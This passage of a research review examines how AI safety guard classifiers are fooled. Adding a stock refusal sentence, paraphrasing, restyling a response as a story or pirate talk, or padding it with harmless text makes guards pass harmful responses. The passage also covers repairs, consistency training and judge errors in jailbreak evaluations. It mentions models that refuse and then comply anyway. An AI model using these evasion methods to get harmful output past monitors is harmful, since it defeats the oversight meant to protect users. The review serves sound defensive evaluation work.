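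The topic figures may not be separate from the position effect. Three of the four averages for defended models are within a tenth of a point of the averages from the two-question test, where many second questions went unanswered. On the first questions alone, defended models were only 3 to 7 points less accurate than undefended ones.

Training a model to resist prompt injection can damage its general performance as an agent. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) tested models on 97 harmless tasks and found that those trained with StruQ or SecAlign failed at the first step, before reading any outside text, in 46 to 77 percent of tasks. The rate was about 3 percent for undefended models and 5 percent for Meta's own version of SecAlign.

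## Refusal phrases that make a harmful answer look safe

Chatbots tend to refuse harmful requests with a few stock sentences, and a response that contains one is usually harmless. But a model sometimes refuses in its first sentence and then gives the harmful answer anyway, which Rao and colleagues call "refusal then compliance" in their instructions to annotators. A guard that labels responses by the refusal sentence would mark such a response safe. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of this shortcut in training data, measured it in nine guards, and tried to remove it without retraining them.

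### Training data in which every refusal is harmless

Feng and colleagues counted labels in WildGuardMix and in GR-Train, the training set of GuardReasoner. GuardReasoner is a family of guards that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, describe its training set as 127,000 samples with 460,000 reasoning steps. The counts cover only responses to harmful prompts:

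| Label of the response | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal, harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Compliance, harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Compliance, harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |
| Total | 21,286 | 43,074 |

A guard that labeled every refusal harmless and everything else harmful would be correct on 89 percent of the WildGuardMix responses and 93 percent of those in GR-Train. In WildGuardMix, knowing whether a response is a refusal removes 0.59 of the 0.97 bits of uncertainty about whether it is harmful.

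This pattern comes from how developers collect responses. They usually get harmless responses from models trained to refuse, and harmful ones from models without that training. For WildGuardMix, Rao and colleagues sent each synthetic prompt to several models with an instruction to refuse or comply, and kept one refusal and one compliant response for each prompt. Refusals therefore make up half of the responses to harmful prompts. With either method, a model writes a complete refusal or a complete answer, and nobody asks for a refusal followed by a harmful answer.

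Rao and colleagues added about 1,200 compliant responses that were difficult for an early version of their classifier, and many of these included warnings or caveats. Because most of the added responses answer harmless prompts, they can teach a classifier that an answer may follow a cautious opening, but not that the answer may be harmful.

The zero in the table partly reflects how the labels were defined. Rao and colleagues' published classification prompt has GPT-4 judge harmfulness only for responses that do not refuse. Their rules also count a response that refuses and then complies as a compliance. Since the audit counts labels rather than phrases, some of the 8,341 harmful compliances may contain a refusal sentence. *CourtGuard* (2026), which re-examined WildGuard labels, also describes responses that may be labeled as refusals even though they contain harmful help. Any such errors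 in the training data would directly train a classifier to use the shortcut.

### Adding a refusal to a harmful response

To test whether guards use the cue, Feng and colleagues took 282 harmful responses from WildGuardTest, the test portion of WildGuardMix, and 394 from the test portion of Aegis2, an NVIDIA dataset. They added one refusal sentence to each response, at the start, at the sentence break nearest the middle, or at the end. They left the prompt and the original text of the response unchanged, so each response was still harmful and its correct label did not change.

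They used three refusal sentences based on the most frequent refusals in WildGuard's training data. For comparison, they added three neutral sentences in the same way: an announcement that the requested information follows, a remark that the topic involves safety, and a fact about geography.

Their main measure is the detection failure rate. It is the share of all harmful responses that the guard flags in their original form but passes after the addition of at least one of the three refusal sentences. In symbols, for a position s,

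DFR(s) = (1/|D|) · Σ max 1[ g(x) = harmful and g(T(x, p, s)) = harmless ].

The sum is over every harmful response x in the test set D, and the maximum is over the three sentences p. Here g is the guard's verdict, and T(x, p, s) is the response with sentence p added at position s. The bracket equals 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The control rate uses the same formula with the three neutral sentences, so both rates allow three attempts per response.

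These are the results on WildGuardTest with the sentence at the start:

| Guard | Recall before the edit | Failures with refusals | Failures with neutral sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 67.4% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 74.1% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 75.5% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 64.2% | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 62.4% | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 76.6% | 8.9% | 5.0% |
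| Qwen3Guard 8B | 81.2% | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 71.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 64.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard originally caught 190 of the 282 harmful responses. The refusal sentences reversed about 106 of those verdicts, or 37.7 percent of all 282 responses, so recall falls to roughly 30 percent if someone can try all three sentences. One of the three reversed just as many by itself. The neutral sentences reversed only about two verdicts, so adding an extra sentence cannot by itself explain the result.

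The last two guards in the table were trained on Aegis2 data, and their failure rates are close to their control rates. The rates are nearly as close for the larger Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard models. For each, refusals caused only about two percentage points more failures than neutral sentences did, or about six more responses.

The failure rate can make a weak guard look robust, because a harmful response that the guard missed from the start cannot count as a failure. Llama Guard 3 1B caught only 48.7 percent of the harmful responses in the Aegis2 test. Adding a refusal to the end of the responses produced a failure rate of 39.1 percent, so it reversed about four fifths of the guard's correct verdicts.

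### Position, size and wording

A refusal phrase can also mislead the classifier when it appears later in a response. On the Aegis2 test, WildGuard's failure rate was 54.8 percent with the refusal at the start, 56.4 percent in the middle and 59.4 percent at the end. In answering models, by contrast, earlier research found that safety training mainly affects the first few words. But Feng and colleagues report control rates only for the start position on WildGuardTest, so some of the failures elsewhere may come from adding any sentence at all rather than the refusal itself.

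Smaller guards were more vulnerable than larger ones from the same family in all but two of the 18 comparisons. Averaged over both test sets and all three positions, the smaller model's failure rate was 6.3 points higher for GuardReasoner, 7.5 for Llama Guard 3 and 7.0 for Qwen3Guard. Size matters less than the choice of family, however, since WildGuard, one of the larger guards, has the highest failure rate in the table above.

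Feng and colleagues also built up two of the refusals piece by piece and tested each stage on WildGuard. For the first, the failure rate rose from 4.6 percent with the opening words to 10.0 percent with a longer fragment and 21.4 percent with the full sentence. For the second, it was 7.1 percent with an apology alone, 16.0 percent with an apology and a partial refusal, and 37.7 percent with the full sentence. A fragment that mentioned the request without refusing it caused no failures.

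They conclude that the guard responds to how completely a sentence expresses refusal. But the fuller versions are also closer to the exact sentences common in the training data, so recognizing familiar strings could produce the same rise. Tests with three more refusals suggest that wording matters as well as meaning. Across all six complete refusals, WildGuard's failure rate ranged from 7.1 to 37.7 percent.

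Guards sometimes misclassify the edited response as a real refusal, but this seems to explain only some of the changed harm verdicts. Five of the guards give a separate refusal verdict, which can be compared with the harm verdict. When an added sentence changed WildGuard's harm verdict to "harmless", it also changed the refusal verdict from "compliance" to "refusal" in 61.6 percent of cases. For Qwen3Guard 8B, both verdicts changed in only 18.6 percent of such cases.

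The order of the verdicts may explain part of this difference. WildGuard writes its refusal verdict before its verdict on the response's harm, so the refusal verdict can influence the harm verdict. The template in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* puts safety first and refusal last. Feng and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### How much the training data explain

A comparison of guards trained on different datasets suggests that the shortcut is linked to the training data. On WildGuardTest, refusals placed at the start of the answer raised the failure rate by at least 10 points more than neutral sentences did in all three guards trained on the audited datasets. In the two guards trained on Aegis2 data, the difference was at most 1.4 points.

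Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) first collected responses for the *Aegis2.0* dataset from an early Mistral model that complied with many harmful requests, so refusals were scarce. To add refusals and widen the range of safe responses, they prompted Gemma 2 27B, a Google model, to avoid engaging with harmful requests by refusing directly, offering other help, explaining the possible consequences, giving educational information or steering the conversation elsewhere. The resulting 5,200 responses make up 30 percent of the dataset's prompt-response pairs.

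These additions are all safe responses, so they do not supply the missing combination of a refusal and harmful content, and they strengthen the general link between declining a request and the label "safe". They may still weaken the link between any particular phrase and that label, because many of them decline without a stock refusal. Or the phrases may be too rare in Aegis2 for a guard to gain much by learning them.

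The comparison cannot distinguish between these possibilities. It also cannot rule out causes other than the data, because WildGuard and the Aegis2 guards differ in their base models and training methods. Ghosh and colleagues trained versions of their guard with and without the 5,200 responses, but compared them only on ordinary tests. Adding the responses raised F1 on XSTest responses from 0.847 to 0.883 but lowered it on WildGuardTest responses from 0.771 to 0.757. Running the refusal test on both versions would show much more directly whether the added responses keep a guard from being misled by refusal phrases.

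Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard further complicate the explanation. Their developers have not disclosed how often refusals and harmful labels coincide in the training data, so outsiders cannot check for the same imbalance. In the table above, Llama Guard 3 1B failed more often than GuardReasoner 8B, whose training data do have the imbalance.

General-purpose models that were not trained as guards can have a similar bias. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 models to judge which of two responses was safer. The two were identical except that one began with an apologetic refusal, so the correct answer was a tie. Nine judges favoured the apologetic copy, by net margins of 39 to 97 percentage points. One was almost neutral, and one favoured the plain copy by 49 points. When the judges compared responses from two different models, the apology had a smaller effect, shifting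 the share of wins by at most 15 points.

Larger judges were not consistently more resistant, unlike the larger guards in Feng and colleagues' test. Comparing two responses is a different task from labelling one, but the result suggests that a guard could inherit part of the shortcut from the language model it was built on. An imbalance in the guard's own training data may strengthen the association but not be its only source.

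### Switching off the parts that carry the shortcut

Feng and colleagues tried to repair seven of the guards, leaving out the two trained on Aegis2 data. They adapted a method from *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) that finds the parts of a language model responsible for a given behaviour.

Each layer of these models has attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, and neurons, which process each position separately. Every head and neuron adds its output to a running total that the next layer takes as input. The repair multiplies each output by a gate, which is 1 if the part stays on and 0 if it is off. Training changes only the gates, not the guard's original parameters.

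Ordinary training cannot adjust a switch like this, because a tiny change to its setting usually has no effect on the output. The method therefore gives each gate an adjustable number t and turns the gate on when the sigmoid of t, a smooth curve between 0 and 1, exceeds 0.5. To calculate how to change t, the method uses straight-through training, which treats the gate as if it were the smooth curve.

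The gates M define two versions of the guard, called complementary branches. The retained branch uses the parts whose gates are on, and the other branch uses the parts whose gates are off. For example, if four parts have gates of 1, 1, 0 and 1, the retained branch has the first, second and fourth parts, and the other has the third. Both branches include everything that has no gate.

Training teaches the retained branch to behave as the guard should, and the other branch to reproduce the mistake. It minimises

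L = 10 · L_correct(M) + L_shortcut(1 − M) + 10 · L_sparse.

L_correct is the retained branch's loss on the correct behaviour. L_shortcut is the shortcut branch's loss on the mistaken verdicts, so it falls as that branch gets better at labelling harmful responses that contain a refusal as "harmless". L_sparse grows with the share of heads and neurons in the shortcut branch, averaged separately for each type. Without L_shortcut, training could leave every gate on and remove nothing. The other two terms keep the shortcut branch small and protect the parts the guard needs.

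For most guards, the mistaken verdicts came from 300 pairs of a harmful response and a refusal sentence added at its start. The guard had flagged each response without the sentence but passed it with the sentence. The examples of correct behaviour were 75 real refusals and 75 compliances, with the guard's original outputs as the targets. For guards that answer directly, the retained branch therefore never trains on the correct verdict for a harmful response with an added refusal, so any improvement has to come from removing parts.

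Feng and colleagues used a different contrast for GuardReasoner, because its written reasoning changes along with its verdict. They looked for responses where one refusal sentence flipped the verdict and another did not. They trained the shortcut branch on the reasoning and verdict from the failed case, and the retained branch on those from the successful case.

After the gates are trained, which takes a few hours on one GPU, the weights of the parts in the shortcut branch are permanently set to zero. These parts made up from 0.7 percent of the gated parts in Qwen3Guard 8B to 8.6 percent in WildGuard. The repaired guard needs no gates and no second run.

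WildGuard needed both kinds of gate. Gates on attention heads alone left its failure rate at the start position at 16.0 percent. Gates on neurons alone reduced the rate to zero but lowered recall on unedited responses from 67.4 to 30.1 percent.

### What the repair achieved and what it cost

The mean failure rate of the seven guards fell at every position and on all three test sets, including BeaverTails, a separate collection with 1,733 harmful responses:

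| Test set | Refusal at start | In middle | At end |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 16.4% → 3.4% | 7.7% → 2.3% | 12.2% → 2.8% |
| Aegis2 test | 20.4% → 4.1% | 19.7% → 5.2% | 25.3% → 6.3% |
| BeaverTails | 17.0% → 4.0% | 16.8% → 4.2% | 18.3% → 4.3% |

The training examples had the refusal only at the start, but the guards also improved when it appeared elsewhere. This suggests that the same parts of a guard are responsible for much of the shortcut wherever the refusal appears. WildGuard improved most. Its failure rate on WildGuardTest fell from 37.7 to 2.9 percent when the refusal came at the start.

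The reasoning guards improved much less than the other five guards. At the same position, GuardReasoner's failure rate fell from 21.7 to 11.7 percent for the 1B model and from 16.0 to 8.5 percent for the 8B model, while the mean for the other five fell from 15.4 to 0.8 percent. The written reasoning may spread the shortcut over more of the model, but GuardReasoner also had a different training contrast, so the cause of the smaller improvement is unclear.

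Feng and colleagues describe performance on unedited responses as broadly preserved, because mean F1 on WildGuardTest fell only from 75.3 to 75.0. Mean recall rose from 71.6 to 76.7 percent, so the classifiers missed fewer harmful responses, but the reported F1 and recall imply that they also flagged more harmless ones, with the false-positive rate rising from about 3.7 to 5.8 percent. For Llama Guard 3 1B, that rate more than doubled, from about 5.6 to 12 percent.

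The repair thus also made the guards more likely to call a response harmful, which would reduce failures even if the shortcut remained. This is unlikely to be the main explanation for WildGuard, because its false-positive rate rose only from about 2.1 to 3.3 percent while its failures nearly disappeared. It could explain more of the improvement in Llama Guard 3 1B. Feng and colleagues don't report a comparison with a lower threshold or a repeat of the neutral-sentence test on the repaired guards, either of which would help settle this.

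The repaired guards still recognise most real refusals. Across the five guards with a refusal verdict, mean F1 for refusals fell from 87.1 to 86.6, and the share of real refusals they recognised fell from 98.9 to 96.9 percent. WildGuard's share fell the most, from 98.0 to 93.1 percent. The share of harmful responses that an added sentence could turn from "compliance" to "refusal" fell from 25.3 to 7.7 percent. Feng and colleagues conclude that the shortcut and the ability to recognise refusals are partly separate inside the guards.

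It is less clear how well the repair would work against other refusals, because all the tests of the repaired guards used the same three sentences as the training examples. Before the repair, going from three sentences to six raised GuardReasoner 1B's failure rate from 21.7 to 28.1 percent, so testing only three understates what a persistent attacker could achieve against that guard. The researchers also inserted the refusals into harmful responses taken from benchmarks. When a real model refuses and then complies, it may connect the two parts more smoothly or give only some of the harmful help.

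The method also requires developers to know the cue in advance, since they need examples of the guard failing because of it. Once they know the cue, they could instead retrain the guard on harmful responses that contain refusals, the combination missing from WildGuardMix. Feng and colleagues did not compare the two approaches.

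## Paraphrases that change the verdict, and training for consistency

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tried to reduce the dependence on surface cues with consistency training. They had a language model reword each response in several ways, then trained guard models to give all the versions the same score. The method needs no human labels, and developers don't have to know the cue in advance.

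In Pinneri and Louizos's study, a guard's score is the probability that a response is safe, and anything below 0.5 counts as unsafe. One guard scored the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." at 0.98, but scored another refusal, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations.", at only 0.41. The word "unsafe" may have lowered the second score, though they did not remove it to check.

### How one small model wrote and checked the paraphrases

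The prompts came from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written toxic and harmless statements about minority groups. Qwen 1.5 4B, a small language model, answered the prompts, reworded each answer, and judged whether each rewording kept the meaning. Pinneri and Louizos discarded the rewordings it rejected.

To test this filter, Pinneri and Louizos used 1,379 sentence pairs whose similarity people had rated from 0 to 5. They report a precision of over 90 percent on highly similar pairs in the main text, but their appendix gives 64 percent for the standard of equivalence they adopted, a rating of at least 4. The filter accepted about 300 pairs, of which 108 were rated below 4. Precision reached 92 percent only when the filter also had to be at least 98 percent confident, and it then found 6.5 percent of the equivalent pairs.

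Bad paraphrases probably made up a smaller share of what the filter accepted in the study than in its test, because only a quarter of the test pairs were equivalent, while most rewordings written on request should be. If 80 percent of the candidates were equivalent and the filter erred at the same rates as in the test, about 96 percent of the accepted paraphrases would be equivalent. Even then, with ten paraphrases per response, a third of the sets would contain at least one bad paraphrase, which can be enough for the study to count a flip.

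Some of the published examples do change the meaning. In one, "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", and the score from Llama Guard 3 8B rose from 0.21 to 0.90. Stronger models also make such mistakes. Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Say It Another Way*, had people check 4,452 paraphrases by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, and found them too uneven in quality to use without filtering.

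Two sets of hand-written paraphrases avoid this problem. One contains 19 ways to refuse a request, such as "Let's move on to another topic, shall we?" Llama Guard 3 8B gave each of them an average safety score above 0.95. But 12 of the 19 scored more than 0.9 below the reference refusal in at least one conversation. A plain refusal is harmless whatever the prompt, so these low scores are errors caused by wording. The high averages indicate that such errors are rare.

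### Flips by confidence band

The label flip rate is the share of original responses for which at least one paraphrase gets the opposite label. Pinneri and Louizos calculated it separately for responses that the guard originally scored as confidently unsafe (0 to 0.25), ambiguous, or confidently safe (0.75 to 1). They tested two sizes each of Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1:

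| Guard | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

Flips in the ambiguous band are unsurprising, since those scores are close to the threshold. The rates in the unsafe band look far more serious, but Pinneri and Louizos do not report how many responses each band contains. The safe band is large, because a rate of 0.06 percent requires at least about 1,500 responses. Rates of exactly 50.00, 60.00 and 75.00 percent are much more likely in groups of a few items than in groups of hundreds.

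The unsafe bands may therefore contain very few responses. If Llama Guard 3 8B had ten confidently unsafe responses and five flipped, the measured flip rate would be 50 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 20 to 80 percent. Five flips among 2,000 safe responses would give a rate of 0.25 percent.

Selection could also explain part of the contrast. When a guard scores nearly everything as safe, the few responses with very low scores include some whose wording happened to count against them. Rewording those responses tends to move their scores back towards the usual level. The study had no placebo edit for comparison.

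Overall error rates can hide this kind of inconsistency. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) gave chat models about 10,000 prompts that were meant to be harmless, grouped into sets of paraphrases. Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B refused almost the same share, 4.65 and 4.66 percent. The researchers then scored how differently each model processed a refused prompt and the most similar prompts it had accepted. On this score, 41 percent of Mistral's refusals counted as severe contradictions, compared with 0.4 percent of Qwen's. The score uses each model's internal representations and probabilities, so the two figures may not be fully comparable.

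### Choosing one target for each set

For each response, training computes a single target t from the scores p₁ to pₙ of its paraphrases. It then minimises the average distance from that target:

L = (1/n) · Σ |pᵢ − t|.

This is an L1 loss, which uses absolute distances instead of squared ones. Pinneri and Louizos left the guards' original parameters unchanged and trained small added matrices, a technique called LoRA, on a single GPU.

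They compared three ways to set the target: the mean of the scores, the median, and their own "skew-aware" target. For the skew-aware target, they convert the scores to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and calculate Bowley's skewness from the quartiles:

skewness = (Q1 + Q3 − 2 · Q2) / (Q3 − Q1).

If the scores have a long tail on the high side, the target is a low percentile, such as the 25th. If the long tail is on the low side, the target is a high percentile, such as the 75th. If the scores are roughly symmetric, the target is a percentile slightly below the middle, such as the 40th.

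Take five paraphrases with invented scores of 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.90:

| Target | Value | Scores raised | Scores lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.294 | 4 | 1 |
| Median | 0.15 | 2 | 2 |
| Skew-aware, 25th percentile | 0.12 | 1 | 3 |
| Skew-aware, 40th percentile | 0.14 | 2 | 3 |

The skewness of this set is 0.15. Pinneri and Louizos give no cut-off between skewed and symmetric sets, and they offer the percentiles only as examples, so the target could be 0.12 or 0.14. They attribute this kind of skew to a few high-scoring outliers, but the outlier here doesn't affect the measure, because changing 0.90 to 0.21 would leave all three quartiles the same.

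The loss has no term for correctness, so a guard that gave every response a score of 0.95 would have a loss of zero. Averaging can push a guard toward high scores for every response because low-scoring responses often have high-scoring paraphrases, which raise their targets. High-scoring responses rarely have low-scoring paraphrases that would lower their targets.

The L1 loss can add to the drift because it pulls equally hard on every score. Suppose that training treats the target as fixed at each step, then recalculates it, and that all five invented scores move at the same speed. The mean rises with the four low scores, and the lowest and highest scores meet halfway, at 0.50. A set that started with a mean of 0.294 and four clear "unsafe" verdicts therefore ends on the threshold.

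The experiments support this concern. With mean targets, some guards no longer scored anything as confidently unsafe. For the smaller guards, the results also lack a flip rate for the safe band. If that band was empty too, at least one guard's scores had moved to the middle instead of upwards. With mean targets, flip rates were very low, but accuracy on BeaverTails, a test set with human labels, fell by an average of 0.7 percent for the larger guards and 1.3 percent for the smaller ones. Median targets also lowered accuracy, by 0.6 and 1.5 percent. Only skew-aware targets raised it, by 2.8 and 2.4 percent.

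### What the training changed

With skew-aware targets, the average label flip rate across the three bands and six guards fell from 36.1 to 14.9 percent. That average is a poor measure of consistency because it gives a band with very few responses the same weight as one with thousands, and it changes when responses move between bands.

Pinneri and Louizos's own results for temperature scaling show the second problem. This common adjustment divides every score's log-odds by a constant. A constant above 1 moves scores towards 0.5 but never across it, so every verdict stays the same. Yet temperature scaling alone lowered ShieldGemma 2B's average flip rate from 35.0 to 1.0 percent, because many stable responses moved into the ambiguous band and reduced the share of responses there that flipped.

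Dividing the responses at 0.5 avoids this effect. The table gives flip rates on that basis, along with accuracy and calibration error on BeaverTails, before and after training:

| Guard | Flips, original unsafe | Flips, original safe | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 59.1% → 50.0% | 0.5% → 1.6% | 72.5% → 74.5% | 0.256 → 0.183 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 79.5% → 36.8% | 1.3% → 2.9% | 68.7% → 72.0% | 0.283 → 0.185 |
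| Granite Guardian 8B | 79.7% → 65.4% | 1.5% → 2.3% | 80.8% → 82.9% | 0.087 → 0.127 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 67.4% → 46.8% | 4.3% → 3.6% | 79.9% → 79.8% | 0.047 → 0.089 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59.4% → 35.7% | 1.1% → 1.8% | 47.7% → 49.1% | 0.483 → 0.444 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 63.6% → 33.8% | 0.8% → 3.6% | 48.0% → 49.1% | 0.483 → 0.423 |

Flips from "unsafe" to "safe" became less common in every guard, but flips from "safe" to "unsafe" became more common in five of the six. Most of the responses were probably rated safe, so the total number of flips may have risen for some guards. For Llama Guard 3 8B, the total would have risen if fewer than about a tenth of the responses scored below 0.5, assuming training did not change this share.

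Accuracy rose by an average of 1.6 percentage points. The abstract's figure of about 2.5 percent is relative to the starting accuracy. The gain is modest, but it required no human labels, and temperature scaling could not have produced it.

Calibration error measures how far a guard's confidence is from its accuracy. If a guard is 90 percent confident in its verdicts on 100 responses and 70 of those verdicts are correct, the gap is 0.20. The error is the average gap across groups of responses with similar confidence, weighted by group size. Consistency training reduced this error for Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, but nearly doubled it for Granite Guardian 2B and raised it by almost half for the 8B version. The largest reduction in the table is 35 percent, although Pinneri and Louizos claim improvements of up to 40 percent.

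### Pirates, lawyers and Shakespeare

A guard could learn to ignore the habits of one paraphrasing model without becoming less sensitive to wording in general. Pinneri and Louizos therefore tested the guards on four styles absent from the training data: Shakespearean, legalese, overly dramatic, and pirate talk. These are the label flip rates before and after training:

| Guard | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
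|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 58.3% → 37.0% | 84.2% → 74.6% | 6.5% → 10.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 84.9% → 27.3% | 91.3% → 82.3% | 13.3% → 17.0% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 20.0% → 16.7% | 68.9% → 72.0% | 18.9% → 26.9% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 27.3% → 16.7% | 88.1% → 78.4% | 49.4% → 30.3% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 42.3% → 18.2% | 84.4% → 56.0% | 9.7% → 4.0% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 54.6% → 25.0% | 90.7% → 56.3% | 11.5% → 10.2% |

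Fourteen of the 18 rates fell, including all six in the unsafe band, and Pinneri and Louizos conclude that the gains generalise. But in the safe band, which is probably the largest, the rate rose for three of the six guards. After training, Granite Guardian 8B changed its verdict on more than a quarter of the responses it had confidently scored as safe. The rates can also change because responses move between bands.

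Training can bring the scores for two versions of a statement closer together and still leave them with different verdicts. Llama Guard 3 8B originally scored a statement against displaying the Mexican flag in the United States at 0.21 and a pirate-style paraphrase of it at 0.85. After training, the scores were 0.56 and 0.44. The gap shrank from 0.64 to 0.12, but both labels flipped, so the two versions still got opposite labels.

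### Consistent but wrong

ShieldGemma 2B has the lowest average label flip rate of the six guards after training, at 6.5 percent on ordinary paraphrases, but it classifies only 49 percent of BeaverTails responses correctly. Training for consistency provides no information about which of a guard's conflicting verdicts is correct.

The skew-aware target can also teach the guard the wrong verdict. Suppose the invented scores were reversed, so that a harmful response got 0.80, 0.85, 0.88 and 0.90 in four wordings and 0.10 in the fifth. Only the fifth score correctly marks the response as harmful. If the rule treats this set as skewed towards low scores, the target is 0.88, and training teaches the guard to miss the harm in all five wordings. The method works best when the guard judges most wordings correctly, and finding the cases where it doesn't requires human labels.

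Punjabi, in *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, tried to control errors on paraphrases without retraining. Five guards, including Llama Guard 4 and WildGuard, rejected 5 to 92 percent of paraphrases of 150 harmless prompts. Many of these prompts came from benchmarks designed to look harmful, so rewording alone does not explain the high rates. Setting a separate threshold for each prompt, based on paraphrases, brought false-positive rates to 11–23 percent, but the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 36–100 percent to 10–42 percent. Four of the five guards caught only 10 to 14 percent, so they flagged harmful prompts about as often as harmless ones.

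### When guards judge other models

Researchers also use guards as judges, to decide whether a model's response to an attack is harmful, so a cue that misleads a guard can distort a published safety result. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses, which a language model rewrote as bullet points, news or stories. New human annotators, who had not seen the original labels, gave the same labels to at least 99 percent of the rewritten responses. This is much better evidence that the rewrites preserved the labels than a check by a small model.

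The judges were WildGuard, Llama Guard 3 8B, ShieldGemma 9B and a classifier made for HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. They missed these shares of the harmful responses:

| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |

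The bullet-point version is almost a control. The same model rewrote the text, but misses hardly changed, so rewriting alone cannot explain the effect of the story style. However, each percentage is based on only 50 responses, and WildGuard's increase amounts to five more missed responses. Llama Guard missed no more stories than originals, but its false-positive rate rose from 12 to 18 percent.

Adding text to a response had a larger effect than restyling it. When Eiras and colleagues put harmless text before and after the responses, WildGuard missed every harmful one, and ShieldGemma missed 90 percent.

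General chat models prompted to act as judges can be even more fragile. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, put a refusal sentence before harmful responses that each judge had correctly flagged. The added sentence reversed 39 to 88 percent of three small chat models' verdicts, but only 0.4 percent of the HarmBench classifier's. It also misled a human annotator in two cases.

### What judge errors do to attack-success rates

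An attack-success rate is the share of harmful requests for which the judge decides that an attack obtained a harmful response. The judge's misses lower the rate, and its false positives raise it. In the test by Eiras and colleagues, half of the responses were harmful. The HarmBench classifier's error rates imply that it flagged 55 percent of the original responses but 39 percent of the same responses rewritten as stories. An attack that makes a model answer in stories could therefore look less effective than it is.

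Much larger errors can occur in the opposite direction. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for responses from four models under five kinds of attack, including plain harmful requests. StrongREJECT, an automated judge, had already flagged all of these responses as harmful. According to the paper's counts, people found 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, though the percentages printed beside those counts are swapped. By those counts, fewer than a quarter of StrongREJECT's positive verdicts were correct.

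On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for each attack and model, four other judges did little better than guessing. The paper gives their average accuracy as 57 percent in one place and 53 percent in another. Changing the threshold did not help much. JailJudge, one of the four, ranked a harmful response above a harmless one only 48 to 64 percent of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's outputs, depending on the attack. Combining judges did not solve the problem because they sometimes gave the same wrong answer.

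Selection may largely explain why these results seem to contradict Gao's, in which the HarmBench classifier, also one of the four judges, was right on 90 percent of 596 human-labelled responses. Schwinn and colleagues labelled only responses that StrongREJECT had flagged, which left out most of the obvious refusals. Suppose a judge is right on all of 800 obvious refusals and on 55 percent of 200 harder responses. Its overall accuracy is 91 percent, though it does little better than chance on the harder ones. The audit also varied attacks, models and topics instead of isolating a surface cue, so it is weaker evidence about the effect of style than *Know Thy Judge*.

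Hard cases matter most for attacks that make many attempts. Best-of-N, one of the attacks in the audit, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, and the usual rule counts a success if the judge flags any response. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, then 1,000 harmless attempts will produce at least one false success 63 percent of the time. To correct for this, Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision. In one comparison, this correction moved Best-of-N from the most successful attack to the least successful.

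Multiplying by precision removes false positives but does not restore misses. Gao's results for a single set of 596 responses, of which people labelled 45 percent harmful, imply these rates:

| Judge | Share flagged | After multiplying by precision |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 53% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3% | 3% |

The correction works for the HarmBench classifier, which misses few harmful responses. The two Qwen judges miss 83 and 94 percent of them, so their corrected rates are still far too low. Gao did not tune the instructions for the chat models, and better wording might have helped.

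A fuller correction also uses recall and the false-positive rate. If h is the true harmful share, the judge flags recall · h + FPR · (1 − h) of the responses, so

h = (share flagged − FPR) / (recall − FPR).

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, estimate both rates from a small human-labelled sample and use them to test whether a model's failure rate is below a safety limit. The sample has to resemble the responses under test. If a judge's error rates change with the attack and the model, as they did in the audit, an estimate from one attack may be wrong for another.

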